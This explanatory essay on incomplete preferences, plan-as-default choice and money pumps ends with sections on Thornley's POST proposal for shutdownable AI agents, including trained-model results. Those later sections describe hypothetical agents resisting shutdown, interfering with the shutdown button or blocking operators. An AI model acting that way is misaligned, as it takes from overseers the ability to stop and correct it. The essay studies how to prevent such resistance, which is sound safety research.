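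### How the order of offers determines the result

If an agent keeps what it has across every gap, the first option it meets has an advantage. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) study agents that meet their options one after another, as when job offers arrive over several weeks. In one procedure, successive choice, the agent stores the first option and replaces it only when a later one beats it. The stored option may also get a bonus, so if the agent's current job is worth 10 and the bonus is 2, a new job has to be worth more than 12.

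An agent with incomplete preferences can show the same attachment to the status quo without giving it a bonus. In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) considers an agent that goes through a list of options and keeps the status quo whenever it can't compare the next option with it. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain them.

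Suppose the owner starts with nothing and someone offers her A, A+ and B for free, one at a time. She takes the first item and then keeps what she has unless she prefers the next item. There are six possible orders:

| Order of offers | Final item |
|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ |
| A, B, A+ | A+ |
| A+, A, B | A+ |
| A+, B, A | A+ |
| B, A, A+ | B |
| B, A+, A | B |

She never ends with A, so the order can't lead to a dominated choice here, but it determines whether she gets the egg or the album. In the case where the dealer sweetens A without announcing it beforehand, she could end with A because A+ appears only after she has accepted B.

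Dividing a list can do more harm than reordering it. Suppose she holds A while an assistant with the same preferences looks through B and A+ and passes on one of them. The assistant picks up B, compares it with A+, and keeps B because of the gap between them. She then compares B with A and keeps A, even though both of them prefer A+ to A. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule gives the same result however the list is divided only if it maximizes a complete, transitive ranking and breaks each tie consistently by position. Keeping the status quo across gaps can't meet this condition in general.

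Simpler rules don't avoid the problem either. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant measures a rule's complexity by the number of states a simple machine needs to carry it out. He proves that every rule less complex than utility maximization is sensitive to how the options are presented. He also cites his work with Marc Meredith on local elections in California, where candidates listed first won more often than they would have if ballot order made no difference.

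Whoever sets the order of the options can influence the result. In amendment voting, a group compares the current proposal with one rival at a time. *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2019) treats the current proposal as the status quo, so whoever writes the agenda determines which proposal gets that advantage. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026), voters approve an option only if it is acceptable and they strictly prefer it to everything they have already seen, so changing only the order can change the winner.

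The same paper considers randomizing the order to reduce this influence on average. But whoever decides what goes on the list can still affect what the egg's owner is likely to end up with. With A, A+ and B in random order, she gets the album a third of the time. If someone adds A− to the list, she gets the album only a quarter of the time, although she would never end up with A−.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn a plan

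Suppose an agent's plan yields a value of 1 for certain, and an alternative yields 2 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The alternative has an expected value of 2p, so the agent strictly prefers it only if every value of p in the agent's range is above 0.5.

| Range for p | Expected value of the alternative | What the agent does | Prize needed to overturn the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Keeps the plan | More than 3.33 |
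| 0.55 to 0.7 | 1.1 to 1.4 | Leaves the plan | More than 1.82 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Keeps the plan | More than 10 |

The last column shows how large the prize, currently 2, would have to be for the agent to leave. This depends only on the lowest probability, because the agent leaves only if it prefers the alternative under every probability in its set. Good news that raises only the top of the range therefore doesn't change the prize required.

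Widening the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.1–0.9 makes the plan more entrenched, because the prize must then exceed 10 instead of 3.33. An agent could widen its range this way after discovering that the study behind its estimate was unreliable, so knowing less would make it harder to move from its plan.

Greater uncertainty favors whichever option the agent adopted first, so this isn't a form of caution. If the agent had planned to take the gamble, a range of 0.1–0.9 would have kept it gambling, because the certain payment of 1 isn't better than the gamble when p is 0.9.

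If the agent had foreseen the evidence that narrowed its range to 0.55–0.7, a fully contingent undominated plan would have included the switch to the gamble. The earlier proof about foreseen information shows that planning to take the certain payment unless this evidence arrived, and the gamble if it did, would have been better under every probability function than planning to take the certain payment regardless.

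If the evidence is unforeseen, the agent may never have given it a probability. Prior-by-prior updating then doesn't apply, so the agent has to form a new range another way, and the inertia rule doesn't restrict how. Two agents with the same plan could respond to the same report by adopting ranges of 0.3–0.7 and 0.55–0.7, and only the second would abandon the plan. An agent reluctant to change course could also keep its plan by exaggerating its uncertainty.

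An outside observer may not know which evidence the agent foresaw. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes an investor considering a drug company that is testing its only product. She knows that the chance of regular performance is one third, but not how the remaining two thirds is split between good and bad. Economists usually assume that she expects to learn only whether the performance was bad. She might instead expect full results, a partial report or no news.

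Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the tree the investor has in mind, which may differ from the economist's. If she expects either no news or news that the performance wasn't bad, she can favor one bet if the news comes and another if it doesn't. Her initial choice then matches what she would do in one of the two cases. Hill makes the argument for maxmin agents, but it also matters for plan as default. An agent that abandons its plan after some news may never have planned for that news, so abandoning the plan doesn't show that it was dominated.

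### Planning with a model that will grow

An agent may know that its model leaves things out without knowing what they are. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes decision trees that grow in ways the agent can't model in advance. Most theories of unawareness assume a complete list of possibilities, even if the agent knows only part of it, but Hammond's does not.

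His main example is Odysseus and the Sirens. Naive sailors see two routes home, a quick one past the Sirens' island and a slow one around it. The sorceress Kirke tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die. She then suggests blocking the crew's ears with wax, and finally tying Odysseus to the mast with his own ears open. Each piece of advice adds new branches to the tree.

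Hammond's agent repeats three steps:

1. After each decision, it discards the parts of the tree it can no longer reach.
2. It enriches what remains with possibilities it had left out.
3. It makes the best decision it can at the start of the enriched tree.

Hammond gives an example, based on Deepak Lal's work, in which an agency considers deepening a village well. Its first analysis covers drilling costs and local prices. The agency then realizes that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighboring villages, so it has to decide whether to pay for a geological survey. The agency's model of the problem can therefore grow before the agency makes its first decision.

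Hammond defines what the agent does at each node without reference to its earlier intentions, so the agent can't be dynamically inconsistent. But an agent with incomplete preferences that decided anew at every step could still trade A for B and then B for A−. To use Hammond's procedure safely, the agent could carry its plan into the third step and abandon that plan only for something it strictly prefers in the enriched tree.

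The agent also has to value branches it hasn't analyzed. Hammond proposes attaching a number to each cut-off branch as an estimate of what a full analysis would have found. This could help the owner who turned down the album, if she suspected that the dealer might make a better offer later. Suppose she has two standards:

| Item | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| A+ | 11 | 7 |
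| B | 6 | 10 |

Let q be her probability that the dealer will offer A+ once she has the album, and suppose she plans to accept that offer. By the first standard, giving up the egg is worth 11q + 6(1 − q), which exceeds 10 only if q is above 0.8. By the second standard, it is better than keeping the egg whatever q is. So she gives up the egg for this plan only if she thinks the better offer is more than 80% likely.

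Someone who expects surprises might not want to commit to a plan. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, models an agent that knows it is unaware of some options and is unwilling to commit to future choices, even if it can make them depend on what happens. Treating the plan as a default requires less than full commitment, because the agent may leave the plan for anything it strictly prefers. But the agent must still keep to the plan when it discovers a new option that it cannot rank against the plan.

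An agent can prepare for this when it picks its first plan. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, derive a preference for flexibility from the assumptions that an agent can only partly rank its future decisions and wants to be consistent over time. If the clarinettist can't rank two careers but one leaves more choices open, she could reasonably choose it for that reason.

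### When preferences change or the plan runs out

Under the inertia rule, the agent uses its current preferences to compare the rest of its plan with the alternatives. This can be dangerous if those preferences have changed. Odysseus could plan to listen to the Sirens and sail on, but once he heard them he would strictly prefer to stay, and the rule would let him abandon his plan and die on the island. Being tied to the mast protects him because it removes the option of staying. Treating his plan as the default would not protect him, because it only settles choices that his preferences leave open.

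A smaller change can leave the plan in force after the agent has lost the original reason for it. Suppose the clarinettist planned to go to law school because she preferred law to music. Five years later, she likes playing more than she used to and can no longer rank the two. Under the rule, she still goes to law school, because she would drop the plan only if she had come to prefer music. Going to law school isn't a mistake by her present standards, though they wouldn't have led her to choose it over music.

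If the law school closes, she has no plan to return to. She could fall back on her holding, which would keep her in the orchestra, or on inaction, which would make her a teacher. She could also choose an undominated plan from the remaining options and make it her new default.

She might also put off the decision, but that works only if waiting keeps her options open. If the teaching post begins automatically, waiting amounts to accepting it.

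Making a new plan can bring back a loss that the old plan was meant to prevent. Suppose the owner swapped her egg for the album, intending to keep the album, and a fire destroys it. The dealer offers her a choice between a painting she can't rank against the egg and the egg for a dollar. If she chooses afresh, she may pay a dollar for the egg she originally had for free. This seems reasonable, because the fire left her unable to carry out the plan that would have saved her the dollar. If the album were intact and she merely felt like making a new plan, buying back the egg would be the loss that treating the old plan as the default is meant to prevent.

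The agent therefore needs a way to tell whether its plan has really become impossible. Whether it has depends partly on how specific the plan was. A plan to start law school on September 1 fails if the term begins a week later, but a plan to study law does not. An agent whose plans are too detailed will often be left without a default, and one whose plans are too vague may have a plan that doesn't settle the choice it faces.

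### Who sets the first plan?

An agent with several undominated plans may pick one arbitrarily and then keep to it for years. By its own preferences, it couldn't have chosen better. But someone else may care which plan it picks, and may be able to suggest one.

*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) notes that people are much more likely to choose a retirement savings plan or energy tariff when it is the default. In the paper's own experiment, subjects chose the riskier of two lotteries significantly more often when it was the status quo. Adding a decoy, an inferior option meant to make a similar one look better, had no effect.

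In the numerical example, suppose an adviser enrolls an agent in either the certain payment of 1 or the gamble, and the agent then treats that choice as its plan. If p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the adviser's choice determines which option the agent ends up with for any prize between about 1.43 and 3.33. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the interval widens to between about 1.11 and 10. Outside those limits, the agent prefers the same option under every probability in the range and takes it whatever the adviser chose.

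The agent can reduce this influence by checking whether it ever adopted the plan. If an employer enrolls the clarinettist in a pension scheme she never considered, plan as default gives her no reason to stay in it, because the plan was her employer's. She can compare the available schemes, discard any that are dominated and pick from the rest herself, by tossing a coin if necessary.

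## Does keeping to plans make incomplete preferences complete in practice?

An agent that keeps to its plan can behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Suppose a dealer with several eggs and albums lets a collector take either an egg (A) or an album plus a dollar (B+), and then either an egg plus a dollar (A+) or an album (B). She keeps both items she picks, and she has a preferential gap between every egg and every album.

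| Plan | Acceptable at the start? | A complete ranking that leads to the same choices, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | Yes | A+, A, B+, B |
| B+, then B | Yes | B+, B, A+, A |
| B+, then A+ | Yes | B+, A+, B, A |
| A, then B | No, because B+ and A+ together are better | None |

The last plan fits no ranking because it would put A above B+ and B above A+, which is circular given that she prefers B+ to B and A+ to A. If she adopts any of the other plans and treats it as her default, she carries it out. Someone who watched both choices couldn't tell her from a person who had ranked all four items in advance.

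### Why a proposal for AI agents needs the gaps to last

This is harmless for the collector, but it matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal about AI agents, which was the subject of much of the debate over money pumps and gaps. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley looks for preferences that would make an agent useful and also keep it from resisting shutdown. In the current version, from Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the agent may prefer one future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

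Indifference wouldn't be enough, because any small improvement to the long run would then give the agent a reason to avoid early shutdown.

Thornley illustrates POST with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it.

| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
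| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because it has no preference between early and late shutdown, and resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip in either case. If it came to prefer late shutdown to early shutdown, it would lose this reason to comply.

### The pizza contract

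John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to remove them. Their example is the pizza that John and David share, over which each has a veto. David values anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom at 3, 2 and 1, and John values them at 1, 3 and 2.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. They start with plain cheese, which is worth 0 to both, and receive two offers. Each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They accept the first offer whatever it is. If they keep their vetoes, they end with mushroom 2/9 of the time, anchovy 3/9 and pepperoni 4/9.

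John and David could sign a contract before the offers begin. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each swap has a 1/9 chance of coming up, so the chance of ending with anchovy stays at 3/9, while mushroom falls to 1/9 and pepperoni rises to 5/9. Expected utility rises from 19/9 to 20/9 for each of them. They also now act on a complete ranking of pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

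If some offers are more common than others, the contract may need a lottery. Suppose the second offer is pepperoni half the time, mushroom a third of the time and anchovy a sixth of the time. If both promises always held, David would lose 1/18 on average, because he would give up anchovy too often. They can instead agree that John's promise always holds and David's holds with probability 1/3. The swaps into and out of anchovy then balance, and John and David each gain 1/18 on average.

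Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They argue that some contract of this kind would shift probability from the worse option to the better one. They conclude that such an agent will tend to commit itself to more complete preferences, which would be a problem for Thornley's proposal.

A commenter on their post points out that with the same probabilities, 1 and 1/3, the pair can miss a sure gain. If the two swaps come up one after the other, the pair completes the chain from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth replies that the contract only has to improve on keeping the gap, and doesn't have to be the best one available.

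Thornley's main objection is that the pair look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. An agent that always looks ahead can refuse any series of trades that it likes less than another available series, so it doesn't need the contract. An agent that never looks ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. But the agent can still assign probabilities to those offers. If there is a 50% chance that swapping A for B will be followed by an offer of A+, which the agent would accept, then the swap amounts to a gamble between A+ and B, which the agent can compare with A.

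That leaves the case in which something else sets a short-sighted agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution and the training of an AI system. Their argument is stronger here, but it depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B, and there are two equally likely possibilities: either choosing B leads to an offer of A+, or choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent picks A with probability r, it misses the extra dollar with probability 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 whatever r is, so giving it a preference for A or B wouldn't help. If the first possibility instead has a probability of 0.6, a preference for B cuts the chance of missing the dollar to 0.4.

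### Would an agent pay to lose its gaps?

According to a related argument, an agent with incomplete preferences should be willing to pay to complete them. In the sweetening tree, the owner of egg A can swap it for B and then swap B for A+. If she tosses a coin at every gap, she ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A+ a quarter of the time. If her preferences were changed so that she still got B a quarter of the time but otherwise got A+, she would gain an extra dollar half the time, so she should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for the change.

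If she starts with an undominated plan and treats it as her default, she never ends with A. She therefore gains nothing from the change and has no reason to pay for it. The same is true under Thornley's rule for looking ahead and under Petersen's dynamic strong maximality, which rules out plans that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley concedes that an agent like this may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, since completing them wouldn't make it do anything it dislikes, though it has no reason to complete them either. A commenter adds that if the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has turned down, its preferences will fill in over time. Thornley agrees, but expects the process to finish only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or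 never happen.

The pizza contract is a plan backed by promises. A pair that adopted the plan as their default would get the same gain without changing what either of them likes. While the plan lasted, they would also behave just as Wentworth and Lorell predict.

### What the agent could have chosen

Petersen denies that such behavior makes the agent's preferences complete. He distinguishes the plans that were permissible at the start from the one the agent happened to choose. The collector could have adopted any of three plans, and no complete ranking permits all three. A ranking that did would have to make her indifferent between A and B+, and between A+ and B. Since she prefers A+ to A, she would then have to prefer B to B+, which she doesn't.

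An observer also can't predict from her choice of B over A+ today what she will take from the same menu tomorrow. Under plan as default, an observer who knew her plan could predict tomorrow's choice if the plan covers it. If it doesn't, she has no default and may take either.

Petersen accepts that unforeseen options can make an agent act as if it had filled in some gaps in its preferences, an effect he calls trammelling. For example, if the owner has given up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A−, Petersen's rule for growing awareness requires her to refuse. She acts as if she preferred B to A−, although she can't rank the two.

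He also proves a limit on how far this can go. The proof divides options into comparability classes. The agent can rank any two options within a class, but no two from different classes. Suppose the owner's options are three eggs, two albums and a painting:

| Class | Options, best first |
|---|---|
| Eggs | A+, A, A− |
| Albums | B+, B |
| Paintings | C |

Petersen's rule always leaves her free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, in this case A+, B+ and C. However many surprises she meets, she may pick any of the three when all are available. If a surprise adds new steps to the tree but no new outcomes, no trammelling happens.

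The guarantee covers only options that nothing else beats, so it doesn't promise that her choice between A and B will stay open. It also requires that if she can compare X with Y and Y with Z, she can compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps in preferences don't meet this condition. For example, the clarinettist can't rank law against music, but she might prefer an enormously well-paid legal career to both. Thornley's agents come closer to meeting the condition, because no improvement, however large, gives them a preference between runs of different lengths. If they can rank all runs of the same length, each length forms its own class of comparable runs.

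The guarantee doesn't apply to plan as default, under which the owner refuses A+ and C every time if her plan leads to B+. Plan as default leaves gaps in her preferences unresolved only when she is choosing a plan or when her plan doesn't cover the situation.

### What the agent does after choosing

Wentworth replied to Petersen that people trying to shut an agent down have to deal with what it does once it has settled on a plan, so it doesn't matter what else it might have chosen. In his view, Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. An agent that couldn't rank "button pressed" against "button not pressed" might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

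Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans doesn't make an agent safe to shut down. Gaps in the agent's preferences have a different purpose in Thornley's proposal. An agent with no preference between two shutdown times doesn't mind which is more likely, so it has no reason to give anything up to change the odds. Thornley's other conditions are supposed to ensure that it leaves the shutdown button alone. Petersen said he had not yet worked out how an agent that met all these conditions and also followed his own rule would behave.

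Wentworth's worry is more serious for plan as default. Suppose an agent plans a long run and its operators unexpectedly ask it to stop early. If it could resist without losing anything, it would have no preference between resisting and complying, so it would carry on by default. Under Petersen's rule it could do either. If resisting meant losing a paperclip whenever shutdown came, Thornley's conditions would make the agent strictly prefer to comply, and plan as default would let it abandon the plan. A counter-preferential agent would still resist. The default would help the operators if the original plan included stopping on request.

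### Complete preferences that ignore the chance of shutdown

Thornley's 2025 paper defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This meets Wentworth's demand that a lack of preference show in the agent's behavior. But the definition doesn't suit treating an earlier plan as the status quo, because an agent that always keeps to its plan over some alternative would count as preferring the plan, even if it sees nothing better about it. Thornley contrasts this definition with status quo rules, and objects that some choices have no obvious status quo.

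Thornley's proposal still relies on agents making a plan and sticking to it to avoid money pumps. Critics of resolute choice may call that irrational, but Thornley thinks that objection hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs agents that can stick to their plans.

Thornley also accepts that these agents will have complete preferences once deployed. A competent agent gives every shutdown time some probability, because no evidence could later raise a probability of zero. Every action therefore leaves some chance of every run length, so the agent always chooses between gambles over the same lengths, and POST allows preferences between those. Neutrality is the property that has to last. A neutral agent won't accept a worse result at every run length just to change the odds of shutdown. Thornley derives neutrality from POST and some further conditions that competent agents should meet.

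On this version, the gaps can disappear from the agent's choices without harm, as long as the complete preferences that remain are neutral. Thornley's full rule adds up the agent's expected utility at each run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user \$1 now or \$3 later, and will miss the later payment if shutdown comes early. Earning \$1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Waiting is sensible if early shutdown has a 1% chance, as in Thornley's example, but the rule would also choose it if the chance were 99%.

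Neutrality doesn't rule out every attempt to influence shutdown. Wentworth suspected that an agent might want the button pressed in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose a coin toss determines what the agent's work is worth:

| Shutdown | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 10 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, early and late shutdown are equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so its work is worth 5 on average at either run length. If it arranges for early shutdown on heads and late shutdown on tails, its work is worth 10 at either run length, minus whatever value it loses by interfering. A neutral agent would therefore interfere if that loss were less than 5.

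Thornley discusses similar exceptions, in which the time of shutdown carries information. In one, surviving after an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful. Surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence, so Thornley expects such agents to put little effort into resisting and usually fail. That doesn't help with the coin, where more effective interference earns the agent more. Thornley also suggests that people make resistance use up a lot of the agent's resources, which does help.

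### Results from trained agents

The training method rewards an agent less for a run length the more often it has already chosen that length in a series of similar tasks. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then perform as well as possible within it. Thornley and four coauthors first tried this on simple agents in grid-shaped game worlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025). The agents learned both to choose lengths at random and to perform well within them.

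In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models and to neural networks that collect coins in such worlds. In the game worlds, an agent can press a button that delays shutdown. On worlds they hadn't seen, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for randomness in their choice of run length, where 1 means an even split. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. They also collected about 74% of the coins available for the run length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the others.

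In October 2026, the researchers reported that some of their earlier results with language models had partly reflected the order of the options. They reran the experiments with larger models and the options in random order. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each trained on 2,048 prompts that asked it to choose a shutdown time and how well to do a task, and then answered 500 new prompts of the same kind. The table gives their randomness scores.

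| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

The models still chose the better version of the task for their run length almost every time. A second test checked for neutrality, which the training hadn't directly targeted. In one prompt, a model could raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% by accepting a score two points lower regardless of when shutdown came. This would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. With the new reward, the share of answers that accepted a lower score to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. On a follow-up test where doing so brought little benefit, the share was 17 to 27 points lower. The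 training therefore makes models more neutral, but not reliably so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a perfectly neutral one presses it only half the time, and would still do so if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length, as they acknowledge. Thornley can reply that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since it has no preference for longer runs, but its user may well have one.

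Thorstad also doubts that a safeguard with such serious drawbacks is necessary, because an agent that cares about people could treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defense, in case training fails to produce agents that do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

These experiments don't settle Wentworth's question about plans. In the game worlds, the ideal agent decides at random whether to press the button and then takes the best route for that run length, so its behavior is undecided at the start and fixed afterwards, much as he described. The language models answered separate prompts and had no earlier plan to keep. The training also depends on agents forgetting which run lengths they chose before, whereas plan as default requires them to remember. An agent that remembered during training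 could earn the same reward by alternating between run lengths.
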